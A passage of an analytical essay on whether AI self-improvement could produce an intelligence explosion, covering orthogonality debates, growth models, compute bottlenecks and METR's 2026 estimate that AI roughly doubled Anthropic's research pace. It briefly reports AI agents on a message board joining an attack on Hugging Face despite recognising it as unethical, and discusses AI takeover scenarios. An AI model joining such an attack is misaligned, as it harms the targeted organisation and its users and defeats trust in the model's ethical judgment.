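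3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The second premise is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis". Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. The first is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If Müller and Cannon are right, the conclusion doesn't follow.

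They then try using one kind of intelligence throughout the argument. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. A machine with far greater general intelligence should be able to do so too, which makes the second premise doubtful.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. AlphaGo is already superhuman at reaching its goal, but it threatens nobody because it can't think about anything outside the game. To be dangerous, it would have to realise, for example, that it could win by bribing its opponent or that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think so far beyond the board wouldn't also consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go. They contrast a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to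 keep reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from concluding that it's true. A very intelligent machine could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would lead it to conclude that it isn't. It could also consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", and the killing would not affect the number of wins, the machine would correctly conclude that the killing wasn't bad.

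Häggström applies the same reasoning to goals. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips each would produce. It will therefore usually keep its goal. It might switch if a more powerful machine offered it enough paperclips to do so, because switching would then produce more paperclips.

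This answers the objection that the machine's thinking would have to stop at an arbitrary point. Its thoughts could range as widely as a human's without its goal changing. Häggström also avoids placing intelligence on a single scale. He counts one agent as more intelligent than another if it is better on at least one dimension and worse on none, so Z is more intelligent than X and Y.

His reply has two weak points. He accepts that the argument is less settled if there are objective moral truths, since a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover and act on them. He also assumes that the machine has one clear final goal, which may not be true of language models.

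However, Müller and Cannon also need a strong claim. General intelligence would protect people only if ethical reflection reliably stopped machines from causing a catastrophe. In the attack on Hugging Face, most of the agents active on the message board recognised that the attack was unethical and joined it anyway. Müller and Cannon had considered that a machine might have moral insight without the motivation to act on it, and said that anyone who relied on this possibility would have to justify it. The attack gives some reason to think present models are like this, though much more intelligent machines might behave differently.

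Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage. So even if they are right about superintelligence, their objection gives little reason to rule out a takeover by large numbers of machines that are good at planning and hacking but aren't superintelligent.

### What a growth model should measure

Even if researchers settled these disputes and agreed on how to rank every AI system by intelligence, they couldn't say how fast intelligence was growing, because a ranking doesn't show how far apart the systems are. Ord thinks people recognise this problem much less often than the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence.

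He gives the example of Elo ratings, which measure skill at chess. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If chess programs gained 400 points every decade, their progress would be linear in Elo points but exponential in the odds of winning. Both are reasonable scales for the same games. A claim that intelligence is growing exponentially therefore means little until someone specifies the scale.

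Chalmers faces the same difficulty, since his argument relies on ratios such as 1.1 times as much G. He admits that an argument that works for one measure will almost certainly fail for a rescaled version of it, such as its logarithm. He therefore allows only measures that fit people's intuitive judgments of intelligence reasonably well, which leaves considerable room for choice.

Ord finds that some conclusions hold on different scales. He calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without limit, so does the other. A player's strength and its logarithm are similar. If one reaches infinity by a certain date, the other does too, so whether there is a finite-time singularity doesn't depend on which one a researcher uses. The choice does affect whether growth is faster than exponential.

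Other measures differ greatly. Engineers often measure reliability by how long a system runs between failures. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails once in 100 tasks on average, and one that gets 99.9% right fails once in 1,000. A system that reaches 100% never fails, so its average run between failures becomes infinite, though it has only gone from very reliable to perfectly reliable. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a physics term for an infinity that comes from how people measure something.

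He warns that METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's tests perfectly, at any length. It might still be uncreative, or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

Modellers therefore have to choose what to measure. One option is the range of things a system can do. Another, which Ord takes from the AI researcher François Chollet, is how efficiently a system learns new abilities from a given amount of data and computing power. Many recent models avoid the problem by using computational efficiency, meaning how much AI work the same chips can do. Ord points out that these models describe an explosion in labour, because the AI systems in them become cheaper and more numerous without necessarily becoming more intelligent.

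Efficiency is easier to measure, but it may leave out what people most want to know. Even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might not produce a system that does well at work that is hard to score. Efficiency could then grow without limit in a model while machines remained worse than people at deciding which research questions are worth asking.

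## When self-improvement would run away

For decades, engineers have used computers to design better computers without setting off an intelligence explosion. Whether self-improvement runs away depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one and how long each one takes. Most of the philosophical debate has been about the first factor.

### Good's argument

Good (1962) sketched the idea three years before his famous paper. He supposed that if people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They would then educate the machine, teach it about its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an "explosive development in science" to follow.

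By 1965 he had a tighter argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can design one better than itself.
5. The same goes for its successor, and for every machine after that.

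Good believed human survival depended on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention people would ever need to make, but only if it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include this condition when they quote him in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because no single person designs a modern AI system. A machine could be better than every individual researcher and still be worse than a company with thousands of them. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) avoids this problem by treating a machine with roughly one human's ability and one with the ability of the whole computer science community as separate milestones. Solomonoff expected about ten years between them. Most of the work would be making copies, which is cheap because the first machine's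 memory can be transferred to the next one without repeating the expensive training.

The fifth step has a bigger gap. Even if every machine can design a better one, the argument doesn't tell us how much better.

### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers rebuilt the argument in 2010 using three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

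1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, shortages and decisions to stop. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument is much more cautious than most predictions of a singularity.

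For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Bundy would accept this premise, since he thinks AGI is possible in the long run.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level system. Some methods can't easily be extended. Chalmers observes that having better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies, and a more accurate simulation of a brain is still a simulation of the same brain. But engineers can extend machine learning by improving the learning algorithm or training for longer. Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, so if one of them reached human level, the second premise would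 probably hold.

The third premise contains Good's argument, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without this, a chain of ever better machines can produce very little total improvement. Suppose the first machine is 10% better than its makers, the second is 5% better than the first, the third is 2.5% better than the second, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, but none is ever as much as 22% better than the original makers.

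Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some type of system that people can build, and only over a limited number of steps, such as 100.

He offers little evidence for it. His main example is Alan Turing, whose design abilities he thinks were only slightly greater than an average person's. He says this small difference allowed Turing to design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. He adds that even if returns did diminish, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion. He thinks the most likely obstacle to an explosion is that people, or the machines themselves, won't want one.

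### Thorstad's objections and some replies

Thorstad objects that Turing is a single example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Even if design ability had huge returns then, this doesn't show that it will after a hundred rounds of improvement. Chalmers's example also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. I see no good answer to this, but it refutes only Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis, which could still be true.

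Thorstad's first general argument against an intelligence explosion is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. The research effort needed to sustain Moore's Law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that handing the work to machines won't remove the difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the researchers.

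The best argument that self-improvement could run away is consistent with research getting harder. A chip that doubles in capacity every two years improves about three-millionfold in 43 years, and keeping up that pace took only eighteen times the effort. The effort came from hiring people, and better chips don't increase the number of people. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their number would have grown far faster than the difficulty of the research. Self-improvement might therefore differ from drug discovery, where better drugs don't produce more chemists.

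Bottlenecks also limit self-improvement. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth can't be sped up, the whole process gets only ten times faster. Building chip factories and power stations, for example, takes time however clever the designers are. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated a similar limit, using agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent picks better hypotheses, but each test takes just as long. An agent that always picks the best available hypothesis can progress at most ten times as fast as one that does so a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random. The agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time to finish, and 902 when each test took 100 times as long.

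The tenfold cap follows largely from the simulation's set-up, which doesn't let an intelligent agent invent a quicker test. Luuk also accepts that these limits are weaker in purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, although a large training run can take months. A tenfold speedup would also be significant even if a bottleneck then prevented further gains.

Thorstad also points to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together makes chips overheat. Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits, but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to bring humans close to them. A limit prevents an explosion only if it is near the starting point, and we can't infer from limits on transistors how much better the algorithms could get.

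The last objection to growth is that intelligence rises much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains. The gains look linear partly because of the scales used to measure them, such as Elo ratings. But Thorstad can fairly ask anyone who predicts explosive growth in intelligence to name a measure by which the prediction is both true and important.

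He thinks the prediction is so extraordinary that people should give it a low probability until there is excellent evidence for it. That is reasonable for the strong version he attacks. Predicting a smaller jump requires less evidence, and such a jump might still be dangerous. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to the philosophical critics, argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly bring rapid changes that matter for safety.

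### The growth equation

To get beyond "returns might diminish", one has to say how fast they diminish. Economists and AI forecasters often use this equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability or efficiency of AI, on whatever measure the modeller chose, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of progress. If r is less than 1, the rate less than doubles, and if r is more than 1, the rate more than doubles.

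Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 a year.

| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 years | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 years | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 years | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 years | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

The formulas for the three columns are (1 + 0.2t)⁵, eᵗ and 1/(1 − 0.2t)⁵, where t is time in years. The third has a finite-time singularity, because 1 − 0.2t reaches zero at year 5. After one year the columns are close enough that we might not be able to tell them apart with a noisy measurement.

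With r = 0.8, each improvement still speeds up the next, and A grows 32-fold in five years, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. So AI can help build better AI without causing runaway growth.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's argument for an explosion amounts to setting r at 2. As Thorstad describes it, the rate of improvement is the design effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement takes. If effort rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, r is 1. Bostrom also assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, which raises r to 2. In his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

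Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall because he thought computing had improved exponentially with roughly constant effort. Thorstad rightly objects that the effort behind Moore's Law rose eighteenfold. That leaves little support for r = 2, but self-improvement would run away at any r above 1.

### What sets the exponent

Recent models take r from an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 to explain technological progress. In the notation Ord uses, it is

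dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive each researcher is. The other two symbols stand for two kinds of diminishing returns:

- **λ** (lambda) is for researchers getting in one another's way. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.6, they make only about 52% more, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate.
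- **β** (beta) is for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, then each time A doubles, the same researchers achieve a percentage growth rate about 24% lower than before.

With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so there is no explosion.

Now suppose AI systems can do all of the research, and A measures how efficiently they use computing power. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. L therefore rises in proportion to A, which adds λ to the exponent:

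r = 1 + λ − β

Growth runs away if λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.2. Each time A doubles, the extra researchers raise the growth rate by 52% and the harder ideas lower it by 24%, for a net rise of about 15%. If β were 0.8 instead, r would be 0.8 and the growth rate would fall by about 13% with each doubling.

Thorstad's figures for computer chips show an eighteenfold rise in effort for a three-millionfold improvement, which implies a rough β of about 0.2 if λ is 1. This isn't an estimate for AI, because chips aren't algorithms and the rise in effort depended on capital as well as researchers. But it does show that r can exceed 1 even in a field where research has become much harder.

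These models also avoid Bundy's objection that better hardware isn't enough without new algorithms, because they hold the hardware fixed and all of the growth comes from machines finding better algorithms.

### When computing power runs short

AI researchers need both ideas and chips to run experiments on. Ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips might just spend more time waiting. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out how much this matters by adding the computing power available for research to the model as a second input.

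The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and good enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Researchers could, for example, design small experiments that reveal as much as large ones. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the supply of chips caps research effort no matter how many researchers there are.

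In terms of the exponent, and using the same illustrative λ of 0.6 and β of 0.4, the three cases come out as follows.

| Research labour and computing power | r in the long run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | 1 + λ − β | 1.2 |
| In between (σ = 1), with equal weight on each | 1 + λ/2 − β | 0.9 |
| Complements (σ below 1) | 1 − β | 0.6 |

Only the first row has an explosion, although the researchers are equally good and ideas are equally hard to find in all three. In the last row, the exponent is the same as with a fixed number of humans, so an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as AI improved. In that case, human researchers alone could have set one off. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

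They then tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years. If companies buy much more computing power per employee when its price falls, the two are probably substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, well within the range where an explosion is possible.

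But as models grew, each experiment near the frontier needed more computing power, so a unit of computing power supported less research. When Whitfill and Wu counted frontier-sized experiments instead of units of computing power, they found that the price of an experiment had risen faster than wages, and their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

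So the same 27 observations can support opposite conclusions about an explosion, depending on what counts as an input. The data are also thin. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they say that this version's estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

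Other shortages could weaken the feedback too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* adds training data, computing power for training new models, and human labour for any research AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)* focuses on human labour and separates two kinds of progress. Gains in efficiency let the same chips do more AI research, while gains in capability shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. If the tasks are complements, a company with a million AI programmers could still be held up by the few people who can choose the experiments.

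### Improvement in rounds

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next. But AI development comes in rounds, in which a company designs a model, trains it, and then uses it to help build its successor. Ord shows that these rounds make a finite-time singularity much harder to reach.

Suppose each round of self-improvement takes a year and adds the square of the current capability, which starts at 2. The first round adds 4, which raises capability to 6, so the second adds 36.

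| End of year | Capability | Doubling time during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7.6 months |
| 2 | 42 | 4.3 months |
| 3 | 1,806 | 2.2 months |
| 4 | 3,263,442 | 1.1 months |

This is very fast, and the doubling time roughly halves every year. Capability still never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount. Anyone who projected the doubling times forward would wrongly expect it to reach infinity soon. The continuous version of the same rule, with r = 2, does reach infinity after six months.

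Ord therefore concentrates on the generation time, which is how long one round takes. He proves that capability has a finite-time singularity if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- **The Zeno condition:** the generation times shrink so quickly that all of them together, for ever, add up to a finite length of time. The name refers to Zeno's paradox, in which a runner has to cover half the distance, then half of what is left, and so on without end.
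- **The boundlessness condition:** capability would pass every finite level if the rounds went on for ever.

If the generation times add up to an infinite total, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If capability has a ceiling, no number of rounds will take it past that ceiling. But if the generation times have a finite total and capability has no ceiling, infinitely many rounds finish before some fixed date, and together they take capability past every finite level.

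A singularity requires infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time, which can fail to happen even if generation times approach zero. If the generations take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total time grows without limit. The first ten years would contain more than 12,000 generations, but there would be no singularity however much each one added.

Once the Zeno condition holds, tiny gains can make self-improvement run away. Capability could rise by 1 in every round, or by 1, then ½, then ⅓, and so on, because both totals grow without limit. If the rounds shorten too slowly, even an enormous gain per round won't be enough.

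Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without ever reaching a singularity. In continuous models, this happens only in a narrow range of cases. When improvement comes in rounds, Ord finds that this normally happens if the gains accelerate but the generation time can't fall to zero. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would be about 310 times higher after a year but still finite on every future date.

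### Solomonoff's doublings

In the best-known example of a singularity, the generation time shrinks fast enough for self-improvement to run away. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the work of designing them. After the first doubling, the designers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

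People usually credit this to Solomonoff, but his 1985 equations were more complicated. In his model, the cost of computing halves every four years if the research community stays the same size, and halves faster as the community grows. A fixed yearly budget therefore buys more artificial researchers each year. If the first year's budget buys a tenth of the existing community's capacity, the equations reach infinity after 11.11 years. A budget ten times smaller less than doubles the time, to 21.51 years. Solomonoff wrote that infinities like this usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he expected growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

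The simpler version would break down before the end of year 4. About an hour before that point, the computers would have doubled in speed 15 times, making them 32,768 times faster than at the start. They would then have about half an hour to design, manufacture and install the next generation of chips.

Now suppose no doubling can take less than 3 months. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, as before, and every later one also takes 3 months.

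| Time | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | – | 512 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 |

There is no longer a singularity, because only four doublings fit into each year and growth settles into an exponential, sixteenfold a year. Growth eventually becomes exponential whenever the generation time has a minimum and each round multiplies capability by a fixed factor. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would eventually be linear.

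The minimum matters less in practice than one might expect. The computers still become 32,768 times faster, but halfway through year 7 instead of at the end of year 4.

Ord thinks each round of self-improvement very likely has some minimum length. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips may take decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but a system that does only this will probably soon run out of improvements, because the model itself hasn't changed.

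He sketches how an explosion might go if he is right. At first, AI improves at the pace of human research. As machines take over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth continues at a steady and much higher exponential rate. Eventually capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling. Physics might set that ceiling, but a lack of training data or the limits of the first machine's methods might limit growth much sooner.

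### An explosion without infinity

A finite-time singularity is a coherent idea, since the growth equation with r = 1.2 has one. Real growth may not follow such an equation for long, but people who use these equations need only believe that they describe part of the rise better than an exponential does.

An intelligence explosion can happen without a singularity of this kind. In his reply to critics, Chalmers requires only a rapid rise to superintelligence. Whether the rise is rapid enough depends on k as much as on r. With k at 3 a year and r at 0.8, capability grows 1,024-fold in five years but never becomes infinite. With k at 0.1 and r at 1.2, capability grows by only 69% in the first five years, though it becomes infinite after 50.

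Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the gain stopped there, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace. Regulators and safety researchers who hadn't sped up too would have about five weeks to deal with what was once a year's worth of progress. So even if Thorstad is right that growth won't keep accelerating for long, people could still lose the time they need to respond.

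It would be hard to tell in advance which path AI was on, because small differences in r eventually have enormous effects and measurements of capability are rough. Strong returns over one period also wouldn't settle what happens later, since a bottleneck could appear or disappear. Generation times are easier to measure than intelligence, and Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report them, especially for the two main stages of training.

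## What the evidence shows about AI speeding up AI research

People who say that AI is improving itself may be making any of these claims:

- **Assistance:** AI does part of the work of AI research.
- **Acceleration:** that help makes AI improve faster than it otherwise would.
- **Compounding:** the faster progress produces AI that helps even more, so the pace keeps rising.

AI can help researchers without speeding up research, just as novelists write on computers but great novels don't appear any more often. Even if AI does speed up research, that would be an intelligence explosion only if the gains compounded, with faster research producing AI that speeds up research further. A chemist who buys a robot to fill test tubes may get twice as much done, but the gains don't compound because the extra chemistry won't build a better robot.

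CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, says that observers drew opposite conclusions from the growing use of AI in research. Some saw it as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools. Measuring how much AI assists researchers isn't enough to settle which view is right.

### How much AI helps

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated research "intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that the company's researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's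 products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR had experienced programmers do some tasks with AI and some without. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. METR (2026) believes that AI probably does speed programmers up now, but it couldn't determine by how much when it tried to repeat the experiment. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and some programmers ran several agents at once, which made their hours hard to count.

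Working faster with AI also doesn't raise the value of the work by as much. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making a chart that is worth a minute of their time but not an hour.

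### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence for acceleration comes from one company, Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR team did work equivalent to two and a half full-time jobs, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

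The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
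| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress in one year. The drop to 1.4 seriously complicates that finding, and METR offers two possible explanations for it. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration comes from scores that better reflect what the models could already do.

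METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current increase in pace, perhaps 80%, and that other causes account for the rest. It thinks these other causes mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident in ruling out one alternative explanation, that Anthropic simply increased its computing power faster than before.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what was missing. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

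The benchmark trend is public, so other people can argue about whether progress has accelerated. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, as is its analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop the pace from rising further. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. That finding bears most directly on compounding, but outsiders can't check it. Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

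### A jump or a steeper climb

Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than the Opus models that came before them, and building a bigger model can produce a one-off jump in scores that looks like acceleration for a while. METR's graph shows scores recently rising by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. A single jump of 14 points, followed by progress at the old rate, would also raise scores by 29 points in the first year.

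METR argues that a jump was not the only change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement), says that publicly released models alone could support a case for a jump with no other change, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

A jump combined with a steeper slope is harder to rule out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fit the data quite well. If that is right, Anthropic's progress has sped up by closer to 60% than 90%.

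METR's estimate still surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if the cause is plausibly AI automating research rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

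Anthropic's statements moved towards that threshold during 2026:

- In April it said that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling.
- Its public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".
- Early in November, in the filing for its stock market listing, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, in an amended filing, it said that it had met it. It gave as its grounds its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

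The August statement was more reassuring than what Anthropic had written privately. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

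METR had been harsher about Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) said the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could do all of it.

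The policy lets Anthropic meet the threshold by expecting faster progress, so the November filing is a forecast, made by people with unusually good information. It adds little to the evidence that progress has already doubled, and it doesn't cover whether the pace will keep rising after that. Google DeepMind, by contrast, lists its own thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as "not reached" in the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to FutureSearch.

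### From twice the pace to superintelligence

Cotra considers METR's assessment far more important than the Hugging Face attack or any other AI risk news in about two years. She writes in her subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

She first works out how much AI must be helping each researcher if it has doubled the overall pace:

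1. AI gets better through more computing power and through better algorithms, and researchers mainly affect the algorithms. If each used to supply half of the progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times would be enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, researchers' output has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so by 4 to 9 times.
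3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so by now the figure would have to be higher still. Cotra's rough guess is 10.

A tenfold figure of this kind means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, including the thinking, reading and talking, not that each has the equivalent of nine new colleagues. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times, which is consistent with that figure, but METR's experiments give good reason to distrust such reports. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which examined an earlier claim about Mythos, called even a fourfold boost of this kind very unlikely.

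The estimate also depends heavily on which of METR's figures one starts from. If the overall pace has risen by only 1.4 times, the first two steps give a boost of about 2.6 to 3.2.

The extrapolation then assumes that the better AI gets, the more it speeds up research. Suppose the pace doubles every time AI makes what used to be a year's worth of progress. Starting from twice the old pace, the first year's worth takes six months, the next takes three months, and the one after that takes six weeks, so the endless series fits into a single year. If the pace doubled only after every four years' worth of progress, the series would take four years. In reality the rounds of progress couldn't keep getting shorter forever, but AI could improve enormously before they stopped shortening.

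The prediction of a year depends mostly on how strongly a gain in capability speeds up the search for better algorithms. In a note on the economics of self-improvement, METR (2026) calls this the most uncertain relationship in its model. METR considers several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade, but it doesn't find overwhelming evidence for any of them and can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

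Cotra is therefore right that a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, and right to warn that this extrapolation is naive. METR measured roughly one change of pace, which can show that AI speeds up research but not how the next change will compare.

### From more code to more research

Thomas Kwa, also of METR, tried to estimate how much AI speeds up researchers, using a figure published by Anthropic. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This does not mean they did eight times as much research, since researchers also have to think, read, write and talk.

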